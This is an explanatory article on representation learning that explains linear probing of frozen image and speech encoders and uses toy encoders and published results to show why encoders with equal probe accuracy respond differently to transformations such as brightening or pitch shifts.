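# Why representations with similar downstream accuracy respond differently to controlled input transformations

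## Encoders, probes and the four properties being compared

Representation learning is the part of machine learning that studies how to turn raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph or the waveform of a recording, into lists of numbers that other programs can easily use. The network that does this is called an encoder, and the list it produces for an input is that input's representation, or embedding. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. ViT-B/16, a common encoder, reduces these to 768. It is a mid-sized vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and relates them to one another. Usually a laboratory with plenty of data and hardware trains an encoder once on a broad task and publishes it. Other people then use its embeddings, without changing the encoder, for tasks such as sorting medical scans or detecting a caller's mood.

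The usual way to compare encoders is to freeze each one, leaving it unchanged, and train a small model called a probe on its embeddings to predict labels. The probe's score on a task is the encoder's downstream accuracy on that task. Two encoders with similar accuracy can still respond differently when someone brightens or rotates a photograph, slows down a recording or plays it in an echoing room. Describing these responses requires measurements other than accuracy.

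### How a probe score comes about

The word "probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares probes to thermometers placed at different points in a network. Such a probe multiplies the embedding h by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and converts the result into one probability per class. Training adjusts only W and b, so that the correct class gets a high probability. The error signal does not reach the encoder, so probing leaves the encoder unchanged. Fitting the probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

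*Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) sets out the procedure in its common form:

1. Copy the pretrained encoder and freeze all its parameters.
2. Run the labelled training images through it and average the outputs over the positions in each image, which leaves one vector per image.
3. Fit a linear classifier to these vectors and their labels.
4. Run a separate set of test images through encoder and classifier, and count the correct answers.

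In that work the researchers ran the whole procedure five times with different random seeds and reported the mean.

Papers differ in how they set up the probe. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which trains image encoders with the help of text, probes the output at the CLS token, an extra position that a transformer uses to hold a summary of the whole image. The probe is one linear layer without the added vector b, so it has 768,000 weights for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) instead averages the output over positions and trains on only 50 images per class. It uses a tenth of those images to choose how strongly to penalise large weights, then refits the classifier on all 50,000. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) trains several probes on the same frozen encoder,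 including a linear one on the averaged patches, a linear one on the CLS token, and an attentive one that learns which patches to weigh more heavily. It reports the better of the two linear scores as its summary figure for linear probing. An encoder's probe accuracy therefore depends on the pooling, the probe and the training set.

Probe accuracy also measures how accessible a property is to a given kind of probe, which is narrower than how much information the embedding contains. Each layer of a network computes its output from the layer before, so a deeper layer cannot contain more information about the image than an earlier one. When Alain and Bengio attached probes along ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, the error on ImageNet still fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last block. The pixels already contained the information needed to identify the object, but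 in a form that a linear classifier cannot use.

Researchers use linear-probe accuracy as a general grade for representations. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) called test accuracy under a linear probe "a proxy for representation quality", and researchers were still using ImageNet probes this way at the end of 2026.

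### How the encoders learn

Four broad ways of pretraining an encoder matter for the comparison.

**Supervised** pretraining adjusts every layer of a network that ends in a classifier until the classifier's outputs match the labels. This pushes the last layer towards embeddings in which straight boundaries separate the classes. The largest speech example is OpenAI's Whisper. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) reports that it was trained on 680,000 hours of labelled audio, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) explains that the supervision is "weak" because the transcripts came from the web and nobody guaranteed their accuracy.

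**Contrastive** pretraining uses no labels. SimCLR, the method of Chen and colleagues, makes two altered copies of every image by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Training then pulls the outputs for the two copies together and pushes them away from the outputs for all other images in the batch. With the default batch of 4,096 images, each copy's output is pushed away from 8,190 others. These outputs come from a small network that is added on top of the encoder for training and then discarded.

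**Masked** pretraining hides part of the input and trains the network to fill it in. The masked autoencoder in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) hides 75% of an image's patches and reconstructs the missing pixels. BERT, the language model that popularised the idea, hides only about 15% of words. According to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), the proportions differ because far more of an image must be hidden before the task teaches the network anything about meaning. The speech encoder in *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) predicts which cluster of similar sounds a hidden stretch of speech belongs to, rather than reconstructing the sound wave.

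**Image-text** pretraining uses pictures with captions. CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from 400 million such pairs. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture's embedding is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The loss is contrastive, but it matches each picture with its caption instead of an altered copy of the picture.

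The boundaries between these families are loose. *wav2vec 2.0* (2020) hides stretches of speech, as a masked method does, then trains the network to pick the true content out of a set of distractors, as a contrastive method does. The audio encoder Masked Modeling Duo learns to predict the embeddings of hidden patches. *Masked Modeling Duo* (2024) presents it as masked prediction, but the main comparison of encoders below lists it as contrastive. Any claim about how contrastive and masked encoders differ therefore depends partly on how the encoders are labelled.

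### Factors, transformations and four properties

Inputs differ in many respects at once, and each of these is called a factor of variation. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, describe an image as the product of interacting light sources, object shapes and surface materials. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the factors include the breed, the pose and the brightness of the light. In a recording of someone reading a sentence aloud, they include the words, the voice, the pitch, the speaking rate and the echo of the room. A controlled transformation changes an input by a known amount, such as brightening the photograph by a fifth or raising the pitch of the recording by three semitones. Below, x is the input, T the transformation and f the encoder, so f(x) is the embedding before the change and f(Tx) the embedding after it.

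*Informativeness* is how well a probe can predict a factor from the embedding. If a probe can estimate the average brightness of a photograph from f(x), or the number of words per second in a recording, the embedding is informative about that factor. Measuring informativeness is ordinary probing with the factor as the target, and it doesn't require transforming the input.

*Invariance* means that the embedding stays where it is:

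f(Tx) = f(x)

An encoder that is invariant to brightness gives the same embedding to a photograph of a dog and a darker copy of it. This helps a classifier identify the breed, but the embedding lacks the information needed to detect badly exposed photographs. Similarly, invariance to pitch is useful for transcribing speech but makes it harder to detect emotion in a voice.

*Equivariance* means that the embedding moves, and moves by a rule:

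f(Tx) = T'f(x)

T acts on images or sounds, and T' acts on embeddings. The formula comes from *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* by Cohen and Welling (2016), who point out that T and T' need not resemble each other. They require only that transformations combine in the same way on embeddings as on inputs. For example, if two successive rotations of an image equal a third rotation, the two corresponding operations on the embedding must equal the third. Invariance is the special case in which T' leaves the embedding unchanged.

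For example, suppose a toy encoder with two outputs maps the dog photograph to (0.9, 0.4), where the first number tracks how doglike the picture is and the second how bright. Brightening the photograph changes the embedding to (0.9, 0.6), so the encoder is not invariant to brightening. It is equivariant if the same brightening adds 0.2 to the second number for every photograph. An encoder that returned the same pair before and after brightening would be invariant, and neither of its numbers could be used to measure brightness.

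Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, observed that every invertible encoder satisfies the formula for equivariance, because T' can recover the image from its embedding, transform the image, and encode it again. To make the definition more informative, they also required T' to be simple, for instance linear, and to be the same for all images. Some older image descriptors meet these requirements exactly. With HOG, which summarises the directions of edges in small cells, mirroring an image only reorders the entries of its embedding.

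For a modern encoder, nobody knows T' in advance, and a wrong guess can give misleading results. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) gives the example of a filter that responds to horizontal changes in brightness. Rotating the image by 180 degrees rotates the filter's output and flips its sign. The filter follows a definite rule, but a measure that sets T' to rotation alone would record a large error.

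One way around this difficulty is to train probes to find the rule, which allows two properties to be measured. *Parameter equivariance* is how well a probe recovers the transformation's parameter, such as the three semitones, from the embeddings before and after. *Representation equivariance* is how well a probe predicts the new embedding from the old one and the parameter. The two can differ for the same encoder. If an encoder is fully invariant, the embedding doesn't change, so predicting the new one is trivial but recovering the parameter is impossible.

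*Disentanglement* means that an embedding holds different factors in separate parts, so that changing one factor does not affect how another is read. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes each factor as "separately represented in just a few dimensions". An invariant embedding discards the brightness of the photograph, whereas a disentangled one keeps it separate from the other factors. Bengio and colleagues preferred disentangling because the person who trains an encoder rarely knows which factors later users will need.

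Older disentanglement scores rate each embedding dimension separately. The survey *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (2025) summarises the best known, which rates a dimension highly if it helps to predict only one factor and gives it zero if it is equally important for all of them. This suits small models built with about as many dimensions as factors. Pretrained encoders usually have far more dimensions than factors, and *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows that this mismatch breaks dimension-by-dimension evaluation.

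The alternative is to train a probe to read one factor, change another factor in the input, and measure how much worse the probe's readings get. The two approaches can disagree. For example, the toy encoder could instead output the sum and the difference of its two numbers, which gives (1.3, 0.5) for the original photograph and (1.5, 0.3) for the brightened one. Both outputs mix doglikeness with brightness, so the embedding would count as entangled under a score computed dimension by dimension. But a linear probe that averages the two outputs still reads doglikeness as 0.9 for both photographs, so the encoder passes the probe test.

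### The set-up of the four-axis study

In May 2025, researchers published a comparison that applied one protocol for all four properties to well-known image and speech encoders. We call it "the four-axis study." It used the encoders as released.

For images, it covered supervised ResNets and vision transformers, SimCLR, the masked autoencoder and CLIP. It also covered DINO and its successor DINOv2, which train one network to match another's output on altered copies of the same image, and I-JEPA, a masked method that predicts embeddings instead of pixels. For speech, it covered Whisper, HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0, Masked Modeling Duo and four other encoders: AudioMAE, which applies the masked autoencoder to sound; CLAP, which applies CLIP's approach to sound and text; UniSpeech, which combines masking with sound clusters; and x-vector, a smaller supervised network built to recognise speakers.

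| Encoder | Network | Embedding dimension | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | ViT, several sizes | 768 or 1,024 | ImageNet |
| SimCLR | ResNet-50 | 2,048 | ImageNet |
| DINO / DINOv2 | ResNet-50; ViT-S, B and L | 2,048; 384 to 1,024 | ImageNet; LVD-142M |
| Masked autoencoder | ViT-B/16 | 768 | ImageNet |
| CLIP | ViT-B/32 | 512 | 400 million image-text pairs |
| I-JEPA | ViT-H/14 | 1,280 | ImageNet |
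| AudioMAE | ViT-B/16 | 768 | AudioSet |
| Masked Modeling Duo | ViT-B/16 | 3,840 | AudioSet |
| wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT | Transformer | 768 | LibriSpeech |
| CLAP | HT-SAT | 512 | LAION-630k |
| Whisper | Transformer | 768 | 680,000 hours, multilingual |
| UniSpeech | Convolutional + transformer | 768 | 1,350 hours of labelled English |
| x-vector | Time-delay network | 512 | Speaker verification sets |

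The researchers trained the image probes on 10% of the ImageNet training set, used another 1% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the official validation set. They trained the speech probes on the 100-hour "clean" subset of LibriSpeech, a corpus of people reading books aloud, and used its clean development and test sets for validation and testing.

Each probe came in two versions, a single linear layer and a small multilayer network. The network had hidden layers of 512 and 256 units for predicting factors and parameters, and two layers of 512 for predicting embeddings. For embedding prediction, the embeddings had unit length, and a linear layer expanded the transformation's parameter into 32 numbers before the probe received it with the original embedding. The study scored predictions of factors and parameters by root-mean-square error, where lower is better. It measured invariance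 as the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and transformed inputs, which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. It scored predicted embeddings by cosine similarity and squared error. For disentanglement, it used the test of consequences and recorded how far a probe's error on one factor shifted after transforming another.

| Factor | Transformation | Range | Properties tested |
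|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | Hue shift | −0.5 to 0.5 | Informativeness, equivariance, disentanglement |
| Saturation | Saturation shift | −2 to 2 | Same |
| Brightness | Brightness shift | −2 to 2 | Same |
| Compression | JPEG | Quality 0 to 100 | Invariance |
| Speech rate | Time stretch | 0.5 to 2.0 times the speed | Informativeness, equivariance, disentanglement |
| Pitch | Pitch shift | −12 to 12 semitones | Equivariance, disentanglement |
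| Noise | Added white noise | −30 to 50 dBFS | Equivariance, disentanglement |
| Reverberation | Simulated room | RT60 of 0 to 3 seconds | Invariance |

A hue shift of 0.5 is half a turn of the colour wheel, so the two ends of the range produce the same picture. Twelve semitones make an octave. dBFS measures loudness relative to the maximum a digital recording can normally hold, which is 0, so the upper part of the noise range is extreme. RT60 is the time an echo takes to fade by 60 decibels, and three seconds is roughly that of a large church. The researchers calculated speech rate by dividing the number of words in each transcript by the length of the clip, and the average was about 2.5 words per second.

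The ranges table also shows that the study did not measure all four properties for any single factor. It tested invariance with JPEG compression and reverberation, which it did not use for the other properties. It therefore cannot show directly whether, for example, a probe fails to read brightness from an encoder whose representations barely change when an image gets brighter.

### What the study did not control

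The encoders differ in training objective, data, size and architecture, so when two from different families react differently to a hue shift, we cannot tell from this study alone which difference is responsible. I-JEPA uses a far larger network than the masked autoencoder, and CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, while SimCLR was trained only on ImageNet. A linear probe on Masked Modeling Duo has seven and a half times as many weights as one on x-vector because the embedding is longer. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT also had an advantage because they were trained on LibriSpeech, the corpus that supplied the probe data, while AudioMAE was trained on AudioSet, a collection of general sounds. The study compares several sizes within the ResNet, ViT and DINO families, which removes part of this problem, but in the DINO family the training data also changes between ResNet-50 and the transformers.

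*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) made a stricter comparison. To isolate the effect of language, the researchers trained CLIP and SimCLR on the same set of about 120,000 images, each with five captions. They still found it crucial to match the image augmentations (the random crops and colour changes applied during training) before judging what the captions added. The four-axis study has no such control, and its test consists of colour changes, so differences in augmentation are an obvious possible explanation for its results.

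The four-axis study measured downstream performance as the error of probes that predict hue, saturation, brightness and speech rate. It did not select pairs of encoders with equal object-naming accuracy or equal speech-transcription error and then compare how each pair responds to transformations. One candidate pair is SimCLR and a supervised ResNet-50, which Chen and colleagues reported as level on ImageNet, where a linear probe on SimCLR reached 76.5%.

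## Why equal probe accuracy does not fix the response to a transformation

Downstream accuracy is the share of correct answers on f(x), the embeddings of ordinary test inputs. It does not depend on f(Tx), the embedding of a transformed input, unless the test set includes inputs that already look transformed, such as dim photographs. A toy example shows which differences between encoders are not reflected in accuracy.

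### Five encoders with perfect accuracy

Suppose every input has just two properties. The class y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The brightness b lies between −0.5 and 0.5, with 0 as medium. Half the inputs are dogs, all brightness values are equally common, and brightness is unrelated to class. Five encoders each turn an input into two numbers:

- A outputs (y, 0), which is the class alone.
- B outputs (y, 2b), with the brightness in a place of its own.
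- C outputs (y, 2by), so the sign of the brightness is reversed for cats.
- D outputs (y + b, 0), which adds the brightness to the class.
- E outputs (y, 2|b|), the distance from medium brightness without its direction.

A probe that takes the sign of the first number classifies every input correctly for all five encoders. This includes D, because b is never large enough to give y + b a different sign from y.

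A brightness increase of 1.5 from b = 0 is three times the distance from medium to the brightest picture in the original set. With encoder B, this increase moves a dog's embedding from (1, 0) to (1, 3), and the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is 1/√10, or 0.316. With D, a dog's embedding moves from (1, 0) to (2.5, 0), and a cat's moves from (−1, 0) to (0.5, 0). The cat's embedding now points the opposite way, and the class probe labels it a dog. The probe mislabels every cat this way, whatever its original brightness, so its accuracy on D falls to 50%.

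The table gives the results for all five. R² is the share of a quantity's variance that a probe's predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average.

| Encoder | Cosine after brightening | Class accuracy after brightening | Brightness R², linear probe | Brightness R², best possible probe | Effect of brightening by δ |
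|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (y, 0) | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | None |
| B = (y, 2b) | 0.316 | 100% | 1 | 1 | Adds 2δ to the second number |
| C = (y, 2by) | 0.316 | 100% | 0 | 1 | Adds 2δ times the first number to the second |
| D = (y + b, 0) | 1 for dogs, −1 for cats | 50% | 0.08 | 1 | Adds δ to the first number |
| E = (y, 2\|b\|) | 0.316 | 100% | 0 | 0 | No fixed rule |

Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, so someone who tested only dogs would find A and D equally invariant. B, C and E also have the same cosine similarity, but a probe can recover different information from them. In B, the brightness is half the second number. In C, the second number rises with brightness for dogs and falls for cats, so there is no linear trend to fit across all inputs. Multiplying C's two numbers gives 2by², which equals 2b because y² is 1, so a probe that can multiply recovers the brightness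 exactly. No probe can recover the brightness from E, because E gives the same embedding to a slightly dark picture and one that is bright by the same amount.

The embeddings from encoders A to D all change by an exact affine rule, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a shift that is the same for every input. E doesn't follow such a rule, because the old embedding and the size of the brightness change don't determine the new embedding. For example, pictures with brightness 0.25 and −0.25 both have 0.5 as their second number in E, but brightening both by 0.25 changes that number to 1 for the bright picture and 0 for the dark one.

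More labelled data or a more powerful class probe would not separate B from C. Positive and negative brightness values are equally common, so 2by has the same distribution as 2b among dogs and among cats. Class probes for B and C therefore train on statistically identical data, so their expected scores are equal for any type of probe and any training set size.

Perfect accuracy rules out some encoders. An encoder that output (y + 3b, 0) would get one input in six wrong, because ordinary differences in brightness would flip the sign of y + 3b. High accuracy is therefore evidence that the variation already in the test set rarely makes the probe misread the class, but not that larger changes would also be harmless. For example, the class probe on D stays at 100% accuracy for brightness shifts of up to 0.5, then drops to 75% at a shift of 1 and 50% at 1.5.

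### Movement in a probe's null space

The tie between A and B is an instance of a general fact about linear probes. For a probe with weight matrix W, some displacements v of the embedding h satisfy Wv = 0. For these,

W(h + v) = Wh

however long v is. The displacements with this property form the null space of the probe. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, write this out for the last layer of a network. They split each embedding into a part in the null space and a part at right angles to it, and only the second part affects the output. The null space normally contains more than zero, because most networks have fewer outputs than embedding dimensions.

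When a transformation moves an embedding from f(x) to f(Tx), the probe's scores change by W(f(Tx) − f(x)). If the movement lies entirely in the null space of W, the scores stay the same. This happens with B, where the class probe uses only the first number and brightening changes only the second.

A classification probe uses fewer directions than it has classes. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) contains a short proof. The probe picks the class with the highest score, so only the differences between scores matter, and K scores have at most K − 1 independent differences. A probe for 11 classes on an embedding of 1,024 numbers therefore depends on at most ten directions, and movement in the remaining 1,014 never changes a prediction.

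By the same count, a dog-or-cat probe on ViT-B/16 depends on one direction in a 768-dimensional space. An ImageNet probe on SimCLR has 1,000 classes and 2,048 dimensions, which leaves at least 1,049 directions unused. An ImageNet probe on ViT-B/16 may use all 768 dimensions, because its 999 score differences are enough to cover them. The representation can still move without changing that probe's accuracy, since a prediction stays correct as long as the right class keeps the highest score. But the exact null-space argument is much stronger for tasks with few classes.

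The null space depends on the probe as well as the encoder. On encoder B, a probe could add half the second number to the first and take the sign. That sum is y + b, so this probe also classifies every ordinary input correctly. After brightening by 1.5, it labels every cat a dog, just as the class probe on D does. Two people could therefore test the same frozen encoder with two probes that are both perfect on ordinary inputs and reach opposite conclusions about whether brightening damages classification.

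The null space of a real probe need not contain anything interesting, as Chandrasekhar and Melnyk say explicitly. They measured fixed random directions inside the null space of the last layer in networks that estimate the orientation of surfaces in photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the non-linear association between these directions and the size of the network's eventual errors rose from 0.009 to 0.015 during training. Some information had therefore accumulated in directions that the network's output did not use, but the association was very weak.

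### The same probe scores in different coordinates

Even when a probe uses every direction in an embedding, its accuracy leaves angles and distances open. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, set out the reason. Multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix G, and multiply the probe's weights by the inverse of G. The two changes cancel:

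(WG⁻¹)(Gh) = Wh

Every linear probe on the old embeddings therefore has a counterpart on the new ones that gives the same output for every input. So the best linear probe reaches the same score on both sets of embeddings, on every task.

Stretching encoder B's second number tenfold gives (y, 20b), and shrinking it tenfold gives (y, 0.2b). All three versions support the same linear readings of class and brightness. But when brightness rises from 0 to 1.5, the cosine similarity between the representations before and after is 0.03 for the stretched version, 0.316 for B and 0.96 for the shrunken one. Judging invariance by cosine similarity would therefore make the stretched version look highly sensitive to brightness and the shrunken version almost invariant.

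This equivalence holds only if the probe has no penalty on large weights and is trained to the optimum. To read b, a probe needs a weight of 0.5 on the second number of B but 5 in the shrunken version, so a penalty on squared weights is a hundred times larger there. Kornblith and colleagues add that gradient descent first fits the directions in which the data vary most, so stopping early also makes the result depend on scale. The four-axis study used early stopping, so its linear probes are not exactly invariant to the choice of coordinates.

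Rotations are a safer case because they preserve angles and distances. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, note that rotating or shifting all embeddings leaves a linear decoder's accuracy unchanged even with a penalty on squared weights, provided the decoder has an intercept. They also prove that if two sets of embeddings nearly coincide after the best possible rotation, the best linear readouts from them are close on average over many tasks. The reverse holds when the variance is concentrated in a few directions but not in general, so similar geometry is a stronger finding than similar probe results.

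Researchers disagree about which of these changes should count as a real difference between two representations. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should ignore rotations but detect stretching. Networks trained from different starting points have similar large directions of variance, and distances between embeddings have proved useful in practice. A measure that ignored all invertible linear changes would discard that information. Stretching makes no difference when training unpenalised linear probes, but it matters a great deal when searching for similar images by the angle between embeddings.

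### When equal outputs do determine the embedding

The conclusion changes if two encoders agree on much more than accuracy. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved what follows when the scores themselves are equal, number for number. Let h₁ and h₂ be two encoders that each output d numbers, and let W₁ and W₂ be the matrices that turn their embeddings into n scores, with no added constants. The theorem has three assumptions:

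- W₁h₁(x) = W₂h₂(x) for every input x in the set under comparison.
- The embeddings h₁(x) of these inputs span all d dimensions.
- Both matrices have rank d, so neither has a null space beyond zero.

Then there is exactly one invertible matrix G for which

h₂(x) = Gh₁(x) and W₂ = W₁G⁻¹

The proof uses d linearly independent rows of W₁ and shows that the matching rows of W₂ are also independent. These two sets of rows form invertible matrices U and V, with Vh₂(x) = Uh₁(x) for every x, so G must be V⁻¹U. If the readout has bias terms, the two embeddings can also differ by a constant shift.

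When the set includes transformed inputs, the theorem implies that if one encoder is linearly equivariant, the other is too. Suppose that brightening multiplies every embedding of the first encoder by a matrix M. It then multiplies every embedding of the second by GMG⁻¹. A linear probe can read the same factors from both encoders, but cosine similarities between embeddings can still differ across the two, because G need not be a rotation. If the set contains only ordinary inputs, the theorem does not apply to transformed ones.

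Comparisons of downstream accuracy rarely meet these assumptions. The class probe gives identical scores on A and B, but it has rank 1 in a two-dimensional space, and no linear map can produce B's brightness from A's embedding. An ImageNet probe on SimCLR cannot meet the rank condition either, because it has fewer outputs than the embedding has dimensions. Equal accuracy is also a much weaker condition than equal scores. Two probes with the same accuracy can misclassify different images, and the class scores of A and D differ on almost every input even though the predicted labels agree. Lee and Kondor limit their exact result to the final readout and expect that earlier layers may have weaker or only approximate symmetries.

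Lee and Kondor show that nearly equal scores imply a nearly linear relation between the embeddings, with an error that grows as the readout gets closer to having a null space. But Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that nearly equal class probabilities do not guarantee such a relation. Their construction starts with a classifier whose embeddings form one cluster per class. A second classifier has the same clusters in a different arrangement, with the class weights rearranged to match. As the weights grow longer, both classifiers become almost certain of the same answer for each input, and the difference between their output distributions shrinks towards zero. The embeddings do not change, and no linear map connects those of one classifier to those of the other. In one such simulation, the difference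 fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related embeddings, stayed at or below 0.001.

The two results are compatible because different scores can produce nearly the same probabilities. Once a classifier is nearly certain of "dog", the scores for "lorry" and "chair" can change considerably and barely affect the probabilities.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in practice. They trained ResNet-18 networks with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. This is an unusually constrained case, because two dimensions leave little room for ten classes. In separate tests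 on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

### The part of an embedding that a set of probes determines

Two encoders can agree on a set of probes even if their full embeddings differ. Lee and Kondor define the "probe-visible quotient" to describe what does have to match. For a family of linear probes, the quotient treats two embeddings as the same if they differ only in directions that lie in the null space of every probe. This leaves the embedding's coordinates along the directions that the probes' weights span.

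Their theorem again needs two assumptions. Both encoders must produce the same finite-dimensional family of probe outputs on the inputs, and in each family only the zero probe may give zero on every input. A linear map determined by the probes then matches the two quotients exactly. With the class probe, the quotient for encoders A, B, C and E is the first number, which is the same for all four. Their responses to brightness differ only in the part that the quotient discards. D has the same accuracy but a different quotient, because its score is y + b instead of y.

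Lee and Kondor tested this on artificial embeddings of 64 and 128 dimensions that shared eight underlying numbers. They trained five probes on the smaller embedding, linked the two quotients, and used the link to transfer other probes to the larger one. Probes for properties within the span of the original five kept a balanced accuracy of 0.991, even after the researchers added 56 irrelevant dimensions. A probe for a property outside the span scored 0.519, close to chance. The same probe scored 0.989 when they linked the full embeddings instead, so both embeddings contained the property, but matching them on the five probes was not enough to transfer it.

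In real data, properties tend to occur together, so probes for some properties can give partial information about others. The amount depends on how the properties are related in the data. When the researchers used eight probes to link two language models, a probe for privacy violations, which was not among the eight, still transferred with an AUROC of 0.68 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Linking the full embeddings gave 0.95.

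The result also depends on the type of probe. In another test, probes predicted whether two hidden signs were equal, which is determined by the product of the signs. C encodes brightness with the same kind of product. A linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.501, while a quadratic probe reached 1.000.

### Why random features also permit linear decoding

The arguments so far concern encoders that have learned something useful. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a linear probe can also succeed on a network with random, untrained weights. Their proof has three steps:

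1. Write the factor, such as the position of an object, as a weighted average over all the features that a random network could produce. This is possible if the factor belongs to the class of functions that those features can represent.
2. Draw d of these features at random and take the weighted average over the sample. It approximates the full average, much as a poll approximates an election.
3. Notice that the sample average is itself a linear probe on the d features.

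The expected squared error of this probe is at most kK²R²/d, where k is the number of factors, K bounds the size of each feature, and R bounds the complexity of each factor as a function of the input. Adding features can make the error as small as desired. An encoder can therefore have a probe score near 1 even when only a tiny part of its variation is due to the factor.

To measure that part, the researchers run the regression backwards. An ordinary, or forward, probe predicts the factors z from the embedding f. A reverse probe predicts the embedding from the factors, and its score is

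reverse R² = 1 − E‖f(x) − Vz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f‖²

where E is the average over inputs, and V and μ are the matrix and the constant vector that make the prediction error smallest. The result is the share of the embedding's total variance that is linear in the factors.

In the toy example, a forward linear probe predicts brightness perfectly from B and from its stretched and shrunken versions. The reverse R² for brightness is 0.25 for B, 0.97 for (y, 20b) and 0.003 for (y, 0.2b). Rescaling the coordinates therefore changes reverse R² without changing the accuracy of an unpenalised linear probe.

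Kutluozen and colleagues checked the measure in a simulation with two known factors. They used a fixed set of 256 random waves to turn the factors into inputs, then trained a small network with 1,024 features to make the factors linearly readable, once with strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, and once without. Forward R² was 1.000 in both cases, but reverse R² was 0.9935 with weight decay and 0.7841 without it. They attribute the difference to the penalty pushing the factors into directions with more variance, because reading a factor from a direction with little variance requires a large weight.

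An untrained network of the same size also had a forward R² of 1.000, with a reverse R² of about 0.2. As with encoder D, equal scores on ordinary inputs did not guarantee equal scores on more extreme ones. When the researchers trained the probes on factor values near the centre of the range and tested them further out, R² was 0.996 for the network trained without weight decay and 0.892 for the untrained one.

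### What reverse probes found in pretrained encoders

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested six pretrained vision transformers on SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals whose positions are known exactly. Each layout comes in an underwater style and a Western style. The models were CLIP, DINOv2, three sizes of its successor DINOv3, and the supervised model DeiT.

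The table shows how well linear probes predict the 12 position coordinates and how much of the embedding's variance those coordinates explain. The "share of ceiling" is reverse R² divided by the largest value that 12 factors could reach, given how the embedding's variance is spread over its directions. The last column is the correlation between predicted and true positions for a probe trained on one style and tested on the other.

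| Encoder | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S/16 | 0.86 | 0.257 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91 | 0.188 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| DINOv3-L/16 | 0.91 | 0.169 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 0.91 | 0.224 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 0.89 | 0.186 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.87 | 0.174 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Three of the encoders have the same forward R² of 0.91, but their probes respond differently to the change of style. The correlation is 0.46 for DINOv3-B, 0.48 for DINOv3-L and 0.34 for DINOv2. This is close to the comparison that the four-axis study lacks, because the encoders have equal probe scores and the style change does not alter the positions. However, it covers only one, rather drastic, change of style, and because the encoders differ in more than one respect, it does not show why their responses differ.

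Randomly initialised versions of the six networks had a reverse R² of only 0.020 to 0.028. Their forward R² ranged from 0.45 to 0.74, so random features did not match pretrained ones at these sizes. But with a ResNet-50, which has a longer embedding, a linear probe predicted the positions slightly better from the random network (R² = 0.95) than from the pretrained one (R² = 0.93). The researchers exclude this network from their overall counts because they had not calibrated its normalisation layers' statistics.

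The random networks also illustrate the problem with penalised probes. With a fixed penalty on large weights, forward R² for the random DINOv3-B was 0.33. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised it to 0.66. Random embeddings had 14 to 29 times less total variance than pretrained ones, so the same penalty restricted their probes much more.

The test on real photographs used 20,000 pictures from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no labels for facial attributes. The pretrained encoders, DINOv3-B and CLIP, reached 28% to 36% of their ceilings, against 7% to 11% for random versions. As before, forward R² was nearly equal, at 0.412 for the averaged patches of DINOv3 and 0.411 for CLIP, but reverse R² differed, at 0.245 and 0.192. Because the portraits were not altered, this test shows how much of the existing variation is linear in the labels, not how an embedding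 would move if someone edited a single attribute.

A high reverse R² does not mean that an encoder is better. On 3D Shapes, a set of simple rendered objects, pretrained and random DINOv3-B both had a forward R² of 0.96, but reverse R² was 0.11 for the pretrained network and 0.67 for the random one. In these images, the object's position, size and colour account for most of the differences between pixels, and even the raw pixels had a reverse R² of 0.84. A random network can therefore score highly if it stays close to its input.

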